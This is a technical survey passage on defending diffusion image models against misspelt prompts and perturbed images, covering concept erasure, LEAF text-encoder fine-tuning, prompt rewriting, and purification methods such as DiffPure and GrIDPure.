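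Zhang and colleagues put most of these methods into one general form. For methods that work on the predicted noise, it is

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c_{\text{ban}})-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c_{\text{keep}})-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c_{\text{keep}})\rVert^2<\kappa$$

The editing term changes the model's response to the banned concept, and the constraint keeps its response to everything else within a small distance $\kappa$ of the original. Some methods, such as ESD, have no explicit constraint. ESD's loss contains only the editing term, and the choice of layers to fine-tune limits the side effects. But developers of erasure methods generally want the rest of the model to stay unchanged, and they test for that.

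### Erasure needs something to erase

All of these methods need a name or examples of what to remove. In the attack described earlier, a few extra characters turned a black bicycle into robots. Erasing "robot" might prevent that picture, but users could no longer generate robots when they wanted them. The next perturbed prompt would probably produce something else, since the attacker only wanted the picture to stop showing a bicycle.

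Erasing a very long list of concepts can cause the same poor quality and content drift that the defence is supposed to prevent. One test of UCE, which can edit many concepts at once, erased some of 1,000 artists while preserving the others. With 100 artists erased, pictures for ordinary captions were about as good as before, with an FID of 15.09 against 14.49 for the original model. With 500 erased, the FID was 72.40, and the CLIP score (here multiplied by 100) had fallen from 31.3 to 21.1.

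Using ESD to erase words for poor quality, such as "blurry" or "grainy", would probably achieve little. ESD-x mainly affects prompts that contain the erased word, and someone who uploads a perturbed photograph doesn't ask for a blurry result. ESD-u might make the model less likely to produce blur in general. But the blur in an attack comes from wrong noise predictions on an unusual input, and training on the word "blurry" doesn't train the denoiser on such inputs.

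Some erasure methods degrade quality on purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes one called DT, which trains the model to produce structurally degraded pictures when the prompt names a banned concept. This makes sense if the only goal is to withhold the concept, but it means that a low rate of banned pictures doesn't show whether the model's output is still good.

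### The rest of the model stays as sensitive as before

The constraint that preserves the model's good behaviour on other prompts can also preserve bad behaviour. Suppose a denoiser has forgotten Van Gogh but otherwise responds to every vector exactly as it did before. The text encoder is unchanged, so a misspelt prompt about a bicycle still gives the same misleading vectors. These have nothing to do with Van Gogh, so the denoiser turns them into the same wrong picture.

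In practice, training checks the constraint only on a sample of ordinary prompts, so the model's response to misspelt prompts may shift by accident. However, the loss does not push that response towards the picture the user wanted.

A small linear example gives a feel for the geometry. The text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion produces vectors of 768 numbers. Let a matrix $W$ act on these vectors, and let a vector $v$ of length 1 stand for the banned concept. To delete the concept, replace $W$ by

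$$W' = W\,(I-vv^{\top})$$

This removes the part of the input that points along $v$ and passes the rest to $W$. Now add a perturbation $\delta$ to some input $e$. The output changes by

$$W'(e+\delta)-W'e = W\delta-(v\cdot\delta)\,Wv$$

If the perturbation $\delta$ is at right angles to $v$, then $v\cdot\delta=0$ and the output changes by $W\delta$, exactly as it did before the deletion. An attacker who knows $v$ can always choose such a $\delta$.

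An attacker who knows nothing about $v$ does almost as well. Split a random $\delta$ into its components along 768 perpendicular directions, one of which is $v$. The squares of the components add up to $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, and a random perturbation favours no direction, so each square has the same average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\delta)^2\big]=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{768}\approx 0.0013\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

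The deletion therefore removes 0.13% of the perturbation's squared length on average. Deleting 100 perpendicular directions would remove about 13%, but the model could no longer use any of those directions.

The closed-form edits have a similar structure. UCE generalises an earlier method called TIME, whose solution Gandikota and colleagues also give. For a single concept $c$ with replacement $c^{*}$, it simplifies to

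$$W' = W+\frac{(Wc^{*}-Wc)\,c^{\top}}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method holds on to the old matrix. The product $c^{\top}\delta$ is zero for any perturbation at right angles to $c$, so the new matrix treats that perturbation as the old one did. In UCE, the list of preserved concepts changes which direction matters, but there is still at most one such direction for each edited concept.

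The 0.13% figure is not an estimate for a real model. In Stable Diffusion, the attention step after these matrices is nonlinear, a prompt supplies many vectors at once, and fine-tuning can change many layers. Erasure could therefore make the model somewhat more or less sensitive to unrelated perturbations. Text vectors also don't spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, so a misspelling may overlap with a banned concept far more than a random direction does.

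Real methods can also capture more of a concept than one direction in the text vectors. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) works with the outputs of the cross-attention layers during denoising. It uses one set of short phrases for the concept to forget and another for concepts to keep. This may describe the banned concept better, but neither set includes a typo in "bicycle".

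### The image encoder keeps its old weights

The first weights to process an attacked input image may be ones that concept removal left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues compare 17 editing methods, all of which change the text encoder, the denoiser or the cross-attention layers inside it. Neither these methods nor those in the other two surveys' tables change the image autoencoder. Its encoder therefore maps a perturbed photograph $x+\delta$ to the same wrong latent code $\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)$ as before the concept was removed, and the model starts editing the photograph from that code.

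Erasure changes the denoiser's weights, so an attack computed through the original denoiser might work less well on the edited one. But an attacker can often get a copy of the edited model too and compute the perturbation on that.

Gandikota and colleagues developed ESD so that the maker of a model can remove something the model has already learned. They did not offer it as a defence against perturbed images, which they mention as another way for artists to protect their work and treat as a different problem.

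### Robust erasure looks for the banned concept

People can sometimes recover an erased concept from a model. Developers have responded with adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbations chosen to make it fail. This seems much closer to a defense against untargeted attacks, but its usefulness depends on which perturbations the training includes.

Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, combine adversarial training with ESD. In each round, an inner search looks for a small change $\delta$ to the text vectors $c$ of the banned concept that brings the concept back. The outer step then trains the model to respond to the changed vectors as ESD trains it to respond to the banned name:

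$$L_{\text{RACE}}=\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c+\delta)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

Over many rounds, the erasure spreads from a single point to a small neighbourhood around it.

The inner search in RACE does nearly the reverse of an untargeted attack. AdvDM changes an ordinary photograph to make the denoising loss large, so that the model handles the photograph badly. RACE's search makes the same kind of loss small on a picture of the banned concept, so it finds inputs with which the model draws that concept well. It would never find a perturbation that ruins a picture of a bicycle, because that perturbation doesn't bring back the banned concept.

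RACE makes erased concepts harder to recover, as it was designed to do. When Kim and colleagues used it to erase "parachute", the strongest attack in their tests recovered the concept for 38% of prompts, compared with 60% for ESD alone. But FID on ordinary captions worsened from 19.72 to 26.42, and the share of pictures of other objects that a classifier recognised fell from 57% to 41%. The losses were smaller for "church", where recognition of other objects fell from 57% to 53%.

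Enlarging the protected neighbourhood to cover ordinary prompts would probably help little. When Kim and colleagues erased three closely related words along with the concept of nudity, the success rates of the two strongest attacks fell only from 49% to 42% and from 47% to 46%, while FID rose from 25.16 to 30.97. A larger neighbourhood would also have the wrong effect on a bicycle prompt. RACE trains the model to steer away from a concept, but a model given a misspelt prompt should draw what the correct spelling would have produced.

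Later methods search even closer to the banned concept. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected 200 prompts related to nudity and measured how far the perturbations found by five methods were from the set's centre. The table also gives each method's failure rate, the share of attacks that brought the concept back.

| Method | Distance from the concept | Attacks that succeeded |
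|---|---|---|
| RACE | 188.3 | 47.0% |
| Receler | 188.0 | 42.3% |
| CPE | 137.5 | 30.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 108.3 | 21.1% |
| S-GRACE (Yin and colleagues) | 22.8 | 12.7% |

Across the five methods, erasure worked better the closer the perturbations were to the concept, but the methods also differ in other ways, and five are too few to establish the cause. If Yin and colleagues are right about the cause, better erasure involves training on a narrower range of perturbations, whereas general robustness would need a wider one. Their method, S-GRACE, also has a term that keeps the text encoder's output for unrelated prompts unchanged.

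Three papers from 2026 still improve or measure protection against the return of a concept the developer has already named. *VisualErase* observes that robust erasure methods still build their robustness around prompts or text vectors linked to the erased concept. *AEGIS* describes a harsh trade-off between resisting adversarial prompts and drawing unrelated concepts well, and tries to reduce it. *Concept Acupuncturist* tests robustness by measuring how often attacks bring back the erased content.

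### Has anyone tested erased models directly?

No one appears to have published an experiment that attacks an erased model with untargeted perturbations and measures the damage to ordinary pictures. A simple test would be to give the same clean and misspelt prompts to Stable Diffusion and to a copy with one concept erased, then compare how far the CLIP score falls in each. Based on the arguments above, the score should fall by a similar amount in both, but a different result is possible.

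The closest existing tests measure whether an erased concept returns, rather than whether an attack degrades the picture. Kumari and colleagues misspelt the names of erased concepts. Small misspellings brought the concept back when they had changed only the text embedding, while changes to the cross-attention layers held up better. But their main score was the similarity between the picture and the erased concept, with lower being better, so a blurred or irrelevant picture could score well.

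*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports a test that adds random noise to the latent picture partway through generation. The test checks whether the erased object or style returns, even though the noise resembles a general perturbation. With the paper's own method, the erased concept returned in 7.0% of cases. The paper separately measures accuracy on unrelated concepts, which was 81.1% for its method and about 52% for two other robust methods. It doesn't report how much the noise harmed pictures of those concepts.

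Stable Diffusion 2.0 provides some indirect evidence that removing a concept doesn't make a model resistant to perturbed photographs. Its makers removed explicit pictures from the training data and trained the model again, which takes much more computation than erasing a concept from a trained model. Gandikota and colleagues found that it produced 417 images with exposed body parts for a set of 4,703 prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Yet in the transfer tests described earlier, PhotoGuard's encoder attack disrupted edits by version 2.0 slightly more than edits by version 1.5. This is not a clean test of erasure, because the filtering was incomplete and the versions differ in other ways.

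### Where erasure can help

Erasure is more likely to work when the unwanted result can be named. Suppose an attack makes every picture look like a Van Gogh, whatever the user asked for. A developer could erase that style, probably with ESD-u because the prompts wouldn't mention him. But this attack counts as targeted under the definition used here, and an attacker who could switch to another painter would soon get around the defence. Erasure would also prevent users from getting Van Gogh's style when they wanted it.

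Erasure doesn't always need the unwanted thing to appear in the prompt. Kim and Qi describe Geom-Erasing, a method for removing watermarks and similar artefacts that a model adds without being asked. This weakens the argument that erasure can't remove a lattice texture because no prompt names it. However, a model learns to draw watermarks from its training data, whereas the lattice is its response to a particular perturbed input, so a method that removes watermarks may have no effect on the lattice. It might be worth trying against an attack that always leaves the same texture, but other attacks leave different ones.

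The most promising relative of erasure is a fix for look-alike letters. Struppek and colleagues call it "homoglyph unlearning", although it removes a sensitivity and leaves the model's subjects alone. They start with two copies of the text encoder, keep one frozen as $\tau$ and train the other, $\tau'$, to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\cos(\tau(y),\tau'(y))\big]\;-\;\sum_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\cos(\tau(y),\tau'(y\oplus h))\big]$$

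where $H$ is a list of look-alike letters and $y\oplus h$ is the prompt $y$ with one Latin letter replaced by its double $h$. The first term keeps the encoder's output for normal prompts the same, much like the constraint in concept erasure. The second gives a prompt with a Greek "o" the same vectors as the prompt with a Latin one. A single encoder trained for five such letters lost nearly all of the cultural bias that they had caused in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

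This works without a banned concept because the correct output is known, as it is the output for the original prompt. It still needs a list of changes, which is practical for a handful of letters but less practical for typing errors. In a string of 50 lower-case letters, there are 1,250 ways to replace one letter and about 766,000 ways to replace two. The encoder would have to learn from a sample of these and generalise to the rest.

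Zhang and colleagues suggest using the methods behind concept erasure to edit only some of CLIP's parameters and correct its response to adversarial prompts. They worry that ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of such prompts would damage what CLIP learned from its vast training data. They proposed this in 2024 without testing it, and it would apply only to attacks on the prompt.

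## Can a model be made to ignore noise in the prompt?

A text encoder that gave "a blakc bicycle" nearly the same vectors as "a black bicycle" would keep most typing errors from reaching the denoiser. The obvious way to get one is to train CLIP further on misspelt prompts, but Zhang and colleagues worried that this would damage what it has already learned. As of 2024, they had found no published defence against noisy prompts.

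A year later, *Robustness in Both Domains* introduced LEAF, a method that fine-tunes the encoder anyway. This did fairly little damage, but part of the benefit was also fairly small.

### How LEAF trains the text encoder

LEAF stands for Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning, after another name for edit distance. Like the fix for look-alike letters, it starts with two copies of CLIP's text encoder. One copy, $\tau$, stays frozen while training changes the other, $\tau'$:

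$$\min_{\tau'}\ \sum_{y}\ \max_{y'}\ \lVert \tau(y)-\tau'(y')\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(y,y')\le k,\ \ y'\in C(y)$$

Here $d$ is the edit distance and $C(y)$ is the set of edits the method allows. For each sentence $y$, an inner search looks for the misspelling $y'$ that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the frozen encoder's output for the correct spelling. The outer step then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. $\tau(y)$ is the single vector CLIP uses to represent a whole sentence. Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives a list of vectors instead, which may matter for the results below.

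This choice of target helps preserve what CLIP has learned. The encoder doesn't have to learn new meanings, because every target is a vector that the original CLIP already produces for a correctly spelt sentence. The new encoder's vectors also roughly match those the denoiser was trained on, so a developer can put the encoder into Stable Diffusion without retraining anything else.

The inner search takes the most computation. A 50-character prompt has 101 places for an edit, counting the characters and the gaps around them. With 95 printable characters to choose from, there are about 9,600 candidates for a single edit. LEAF samples them in two steps. It tries a space in each of 50 random places and keeps the place where the space does the most harm. Then it tries 50 random characters in that place and keeps the most harmful one. This takes 100 trials per prompt, whatever the prompt's length,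 so a graphics processor can handle many prompts at once.

The researchers compared LEAF's attack with Charmer, a more thorough attack from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). LEAF needed about 3 seconds to attack 128 sentences, while the fastest version of Charmer needed about 15. A small CLIP model was almost equally robust whichever attack it was trained with.

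The set $C(y)$ excludes edits that form new English words. Without this rule, the search turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and Stable Diffusion correctly drew what the new words described. The program enforces the rule by counting dictionary words and accepting an edit only if the count falls. For example, "A stop sign" contains three English words, so the program accepts "A stox sign", which contains two, and rejects "a shop sign", which contains three.

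The final training run used 80,000 captions, one edit per caption and 30 passes through the data. It fitted on a single graphics processor.

### What the training gains and what it costs

The main tests used ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP whose text encoder is in Stable Diffusion 1.5. One test measured how often CLIP matched news articles to the correct topic out of four after Charmer changed one character. Another had CLIP sort clean ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes by comparing them with short captions. Some models also had a robust version of CLIP's image encoder, which is separate from Stable Diffusion's image autoencoder.

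| CLIP image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet accuracy | News accuracy, clean | News accuracy, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 76.4% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| robust | ordinary | 74.7% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| ordinary | LEAF | 73.4% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| robust | LEAF | 72.6% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The paper's main result is a rise in accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.3% (63.2% in its detailed results), using the robust image encoder throughout. When only the text encoder changes, accuracy under attack rises from 44.7% to 60.1%, and ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.4% to 73.4%. Two larger versions of CLIP lost only 0.2 and 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues were right that fine-tuning does some damage, but they seem to have overestimated it.

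However, ImageNet covers mostly familiar objects. On satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.7% when both encoders were robust. The change to the image encoder may explain most of that loss, but the experiment didn't separate its effect from the other encoder's.

Training on random edits that obeyed the word rule, without a clever search, raised news accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 54.4%, about half of the full gain. A developer who only wants to handle ordinary typing errors might find this enough.

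The word rule affects clean accuracy more than accuracy under attack. The original model scored 74.7% on ImageNet. After LEAF training, it scored 72.6% with the rule and 65.5% without it. Dropping the rule raised news accuracy under attack by only 3 points. Clean accuracy probably falls further without the rule because an encoder trained to treat "beer" as a misspelt "bear" becomes worse at telling beer from bears. A plot of the vectors for ten ImageNet classes showed that stronger training without the rule pushed the classes closer together.

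LEAF also helped with image search, measured by recall, the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right picture first. Two edits to the captions lowered the ordinary model's recall from 49.1% to 30.7%. When both encoders were robust, recall was 48.7% on clean captions and 40.2% after two edits.

### Smaller gains in the pictures themselves

The researchers then put the LEAF encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. For each caption, they used Charmer to search for edits that moved the text vector as far as possible from the original, under the same rule against new words. The table gives the average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) between the original caption and the generated picture. The captions come from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

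| Model and text encoder | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary | 31.5 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 19.5 | 17.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEAF | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 22.6 | 20.3 |
| SDXL, ordinary | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 21.5 | 19.1 |
| SDXL, LEAF | 31.8 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 22.5 |

With two edits, LEAF reduced the drop in CLIP score by about a third in both models, but most of the damage remained. The gain was smallest for a single edit in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In that case, the LEAF encoder scored slightly lower than the ordinary one on a second set of captions, Flickr30k (30.4 against 30.7).

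The examples look better than these averages. Given attacked captions about a bear, a woman on skis and a group photograph, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the ordinary encoder produced pictures involving a footballer, a lizard and a gun. With LEAF, the pictures stayed closer to the topic. In the SDXL comparison of five captions mentioned earlier, all five pictures made with LEAF resembled the originals, though one had the wrong number of objects.

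Oddly, LEAF improved the vectors much more than the pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, one edit lowered the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked captions to 0.56 with the ordinary encoder but only to 0.87 with LEAF, yet the CLIP scores differed by less than half a point. One possible explanation is that LEAF trains the summary vector for the sentence, while the denoiser uses the list of vectors for its parts, which may still be badly disturbed. Another is that LEAF shrinks the distances between sentences in general, so 0.87 indicates less similarity than it would with the ordinary encoder. Applying the loss to the whole list would directly test the first explanation.

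### Attacks that LEAF was not trained for

LEAF trains only on changes to characters, not on attacks that replace whole words, because replacing words often changes the meaning of a sentence. This is sensible, but the training doesn't cover attacks like the one by Du and colleagues, which adds ordinary words to the prompt.

The attacks on Stable Diffusion also used only the text encoder to choose misspellings. An attacker who generates pictures and picks the misspelling that spoils them most may find weaknesses that this test missed. The 2023 study of typos gives some reason to expect this. One of its attacks drove the pictures away from the prompt while keeping the text vectors close to the originals, and LEAF similarly keeps those vectors close.

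The researchers also did not study an attacker who perturbs text and image together. They trained the two CLIP encoders separately and acknowledge that a joint attack might still succeed. Such an attack could occur in practice, because someone who edits a photograph with a written instruction supplies both inputs.

An independent test suggests that the training carries over to everyday errors. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, point out that LEAF inserts symbols and digits that real users rarely type. They altered 190 queries from a video search competition and measured how much this changed the way several versions of CLIP ranked a large collection of video frames. The LEAF version of ViT-H/14 was among the most stable when they changed letters, capitals or punctuation, although its rankings still changed. It also remained sensitive to paraphrases,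 which LEAF does not train for.

### Correcting the prompt first

A developer can also repair the prompt before it reaches the image model, without changing the model. The simplest way is to correct the spelling. Early tests on text classifiers suggested that this would be enough, but they did not let the attacker change the first or last letter of a word, alter words of fewer than four letters or change the same word twice. When *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* removed these restrictions, the Charmer attack defeated the spelling correctors every time.

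That experiment used text classifiers, so it doesn't measure how well a corrector would protect an image generator. But the assumptions also fail for image generators. Charmer's edits against SDXL included changing "bookcase" to "zookcase" and "grass" to "@rass", which both replace the first letter.

A modern language model would probably read "zookcase" correctly, because it can use the rest of the sentence. Many image generators already use such a model to rewrite the prompt, mainly to clarify or expand short requests. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes one such generator, whose rewriter is meant to translate the user's intent and never give a worse result than the unchanged prompt. *Lens* (2026) pursues a similar aim by instructing its rewriter not to change the objects, attributes, actions or relationships that the user described, and to leave a sufficiently detailed prompt almost untouched.

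A fluent rewrite can still miss these aims. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) addresses rewrites that read well but lead to a wrong picture, for example because they mishandle a count or the word "no". It generates a picture from the rewrite and has a model that handles both text and images compare the picture with the original prompt. If the picture clearly violates the prompt, the model identifies the part of the rewrite responsible and revises it. *VisualPrompter* (2025), which also uses feedback from the picture, reports that on one benchmark it was the only method compared that notably improved the match with the prompt, though it caused slight losses in some categories.

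Feedback from the picture could help against an attack as well. If a misspelt request for a bicycle produces robots, the checking model can detect the mismatch without identifying the error in the text encoder. This requires generating at least one extra picture per request, and the checker must itself interpret the misspelt prompt correctly. An attacker who knows about the rewriter can also search for prompts that it rewrites incorrectly. These systems were built for vague prompts, so good results on ordinary requests are weak evidence that they would withstand such a search.

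Sometimes the user wants the misspelling. If a designer asks for a shop sign that reads "Kwik Kleen", a rewriter that corrects the spelling will spoil the request. It therefore has to distinguish words that describe the scene from words that should appear in it. Image models already have trouble reproducing misspellings. When *Imag-Eval* (2026) put typos into text meant to appear in the picture, models drew a different misspelling from the one in the prompt in about 30% of cases.

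### Larger and different text encoders

Newer image generators might tolerate noise simply because they have better text encoders. *oboro* (2025) describes T5, the extra encoder in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, as better than CLIP at interpreting sentence structure and spelling.

Diffusion models can still fail on misspelled prompts. Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, gave Stable Diffusion 3 the prompt "An image of dg in blak" and got a person, whereas the correctly spelled prompt had produced a dog. In SDXL, a few missing letters in the description of a blonde girl changed the style of the picture, which had been realistic. These are single examples, and "dg" is a severe error in such a short prompt, so they show that failures happen but not how often.

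Larger tests with ordinary noise are more encouraging. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested eight models on image descriptions changed in ways meant to preserve their structure and meaning. It did not search for the most harmful change.

| Model | CLIP score, original prompt | CLIP score, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Playground 2.5 | 33.64 | 32.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 33.44 | 32.58 |
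| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 32.05 | 32.00 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32.97 | 33.16 |

Playground had the largest average loss of the eight, at 1.4 points. In the LEAF experiments, a single well-chosen edit lowered SDXL's score by 3.6 points. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that much of the damage comes from searching for a bad edit. DALL-E 3's small improvement may be related to the way it expands prompts before drawing them, though the difference is too small to conclude much.

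Averages can also hide changes in individual pictures. The same benchmark reports a robustness score based on the relative change in CLIP score, and FLUX scored 94.7 out of 100 although its average CLIP score hardly changed. Gains on some prompts must have cancelled losses on others, and some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Rewording a prompt causes more problems than misspelling it. *MetaLogic* (2025) tested FLUX and DALL-E 3 with pairs of prompts that were worded differently but logically equivalent. When the prompts differed only in the order of their parts, as in "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat", the two pictures failed to match in 54% of cases. The rate rose to 86% for more complicated rearrangements. Two pictures from the same prompt would presumably fail to match sometimes too, but the increase with logical complexity suggests that wording matters.

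Using a large language model as the text encoder has its own weaknesses. Tran and Rossetto tested a version of CLIP that encodes text with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model. It was among the most stable models under small spelling changes and tolerated paraphrases better than the others. But it did consistently badly when they cut queries down to keywords, which is how many people write prompts.

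### Prompts with several objects

Many methods that improve "robustness" in text-to-image models address a different problem, in which the model fails to follow a prompt that contains no noise. For example, a user asks for a cat and a frog, and the model draws only the cat or gives it the frog's colour. Attend-and-Excite, a well-known fix from 2023, adjusts the latent image during generation so that each named object receives strong attention somewhere in it.

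This wouldn't repair a misspelt prompt. If the text encoder encodes a misspelt "bicycle" as something like a robot, stronger attention to that word may only make the robot clearer.

More recent methods check the finished picture. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) breaks a prompt into separate statements, tests each against the picture, and rewrites the prompt to fix missing objects, wrong counts or wrong relations. Like the other feedback methods, this check could also catch drift caused by noise if it parses the noisy prompt correctly. All eight models in the 2025 benchmark struggled with scenes containing several objects, so the original problem is still far from solved.

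### When should a changed word change the picture?

Every defence in this section depends on a judgement about which edits preserve meaning. Zhang and colleagues criticise the 2023 study of typos for misspelling keywords such as "astronaut" and "horse", because the picture might reasonably be expected to change when these words do. They would prefer to test subtler noise outside the keywords, such as a zero in place of the letter O or "helloo" for "hello".

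This seems too strict for a defence. People misspell important words as well as unimportant ones, and a reader who sees "a hrose in a field" knows what to picture. A better criterion is whether a typical reader would still recover the original request from the whole prompt. "A big burly grizzly beer" in front of some grass is probably still a bear, even though "beer" is a real word. But "a shop sign" is a different request from "a stop sign", and a reader couldn't tell from the phrase that it was a mistake.

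LEAF's word count approximates this judgement with little computation, but it errs in both directions. It let "grass" become "grads" because the dictionary doesn't contain that abbreviation. It would reject "read ball" as a misspelling of "red ball" because "read" is an English word, though most readers would recognise the typo. A typo in a brand name missing from the dictionary doesn't lower the count either, so the encoder never trains on it.

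A good text encoder has to ignore some changes and respond to others, so a test needs both kinds. For each caption, *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) produces paraphrases, by adding phrases such as "an image of" or substituting synonyms, and versions with a changed meaning. An encoder that gave every caption the same vector would pass the paraphrase half of such a test and fail the other. The LEAF models trained without the word rule moved somewhat toward that failure, so their drop in performance on ImageNet matters even to someone who only cares about typing errors.

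Personalised models complicate this further because they rely on made-up names such as "sks". A spelling corrector might turn "sks dog" into "sky dog". LEAF could cause a milder version of this problem. Changing "sky" to "sks" obeys its word rule, so training on a caption containing "sky" may bring the encodings of the two words closer together. Fine-tuning a few DreamBooth models with and without the LEAF encoder would show whether this makes new names harder to learn.

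## Can perturbed images be cleaned first?

A user can clean a suspicious image before editing it or training on it, which researchers call purification. This leaves the image model unchanged, and one procedure can work against many attacks, including ones its designers have never seen. The hard part is removing the perturbation while keeping the details that the model should edit or learn. Nearly all the tests below use perturbations meant to protect people's pictures, so a successful defence also removes that protection.

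### Compression, blur and resizing

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and many perturbations consist mostly of fine detail. In *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested compression and blurring on face photographs perturbed with AdvDM. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the photographs with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The faces it then generated had an FID of 119.8 when the photographs were clean and 424.7 when they were perturbed. Compressing the perturbed photographs before fine-tuning lowered the FID to 129.8, and blurring them lowered it to 119.2, so either method removed almost all of the damage.

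Owners can prepare for such changes by optimising a perturbation over many randomly altered copies of the image. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the FID after JPEG compression rose only from 129.8 to 137.1.

Simple cleaning doesn't always work well. In *IMPRESS*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on paintings protected by Glaze and used a classifier to check how often the new pictures matched the artist's style. The rate was 95.4% for clean paintings and 42.9% for protected ones. Heavy JPEG compression of the protected paintings raised it to 67.6%, and shrinking them to half size and back raised it to 68.0%. In Xue and Chen's tests of image editing with strong AdvDM perturbations (16/255), JPEG compression barely changed the FID, which was 166 for clean images, 297 for perturbed ones and 296 for perturbed ones after compression.

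### Adding noise and taking it out again

Cao and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the glazed paintings, which didn't help at all (40.9%). In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduce DiffPure, a method to protect image classifiers. It also adds noise to the perturbed image, as in diffusion training, up to some step $t^*$, but then a diffusion model trained on clean images removes the noise step by step.

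Adding noise and then denoising can work because the noise largely masks the perturbation, and the denoiser replaces both with detail typical of clean images. In a rough calculation on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a perturbation budget of 8 levels out of 255 allows changes of about 0.06. With the noise schedule described at the start, 100 of the 1,000 steps add random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is five times as large.

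Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about the choice of $t^*$. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after $t$ steps of noise and $q_t$ the distribution of perturbed images after the same steps. The first theorem states that the two never move apart:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t)\le 0$$

This holds for any two distributions, so noise also brings pictures of cats and dogs closer together. Too much of it therefore destroys the content along with the perturbation. The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$. With high probability, and if the network's output stays within a fixed limit,

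$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\ \le\ \lVert\delta\rVert+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1+\gamma\,C_2$$

where $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$ and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The bound limits the harm that purification can do. It never falls below $\lVert\delta\rVert$, though, so it doesn't prove that purification removes anything. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

The evidence for classifiers is fairly good. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a classifier with DiffPure was right 70.6% of the time under an attack that took the defence into account, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier method that used no extra training data. Randomness seems to matter a lot, because a version that removed the noise deterministically reached only 39.9%. Harder images remain a problem. On ImageNet, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) report in *NADD* a record accuracy of 44.2% under attack.

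Purification has to preserve more detail for image generators than for classifiers. A classifier can still recognize a dog in a slightly smoothed image, but a generator trained on smoothed brushwork learns to reproduce the smoothing. Zhao and colleagues found that DiffPure with few noise steps left some of the perturbation in place, while more steps changed the structure of the picture. The diffusion model they used for cleaning works at 256 by 256 pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion usually trains on images of at least 512 by 512.

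### Cleaning in small overlapping patches

Zhao and colleagues developed GrIDPure to deal with both problems. It cuts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into nine overlapping patches of 256 by 256, and joins the four corners into a tenth patch so that every part of the picture lies in at least two. DiffPure then cleans each patch with only a little noise. GrIDPure averages the overlapping areas to get a cleaned picture $\tilde x_i$, and mixes some of the previous version $x_i$ back in to preserve its structure:

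$$x_{i+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde x_i+\gamma\,x_i$$

Here $\gamma$ is a mixing weight. The whole process repeats many times because one light pass is too weak. Later tests of GrIDPure used 10 noise steps per pass. By the calculation above, these steps add noise of about 0.04, which is less than the perturbation.

Pictures cleaned with GrIDPure stayed much closer to the originals than those cleaned with DiffPure. For pictures perturbed with AdvDM, structural similarity to the clean versions was 0.92 after GrIDPure, compared with 0.70 after DiffPure with 50 noise steps and 0.64 with 100. The gains from fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on the cleaned pictures were less consistent. On faces, GrIDPure gave an FID of 121.4, clearly better than DiffPure with 50 steps (192.9) but not with 100 (117.7). On paintings protected with Glaze, all three scores were between 195 and 203. Zhao and colleagues warn that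 cleaning can remove the texture of oil paint, which is hard to separate from a perturbation. Cleaning one picture took about two minutes on a single graphics processor.

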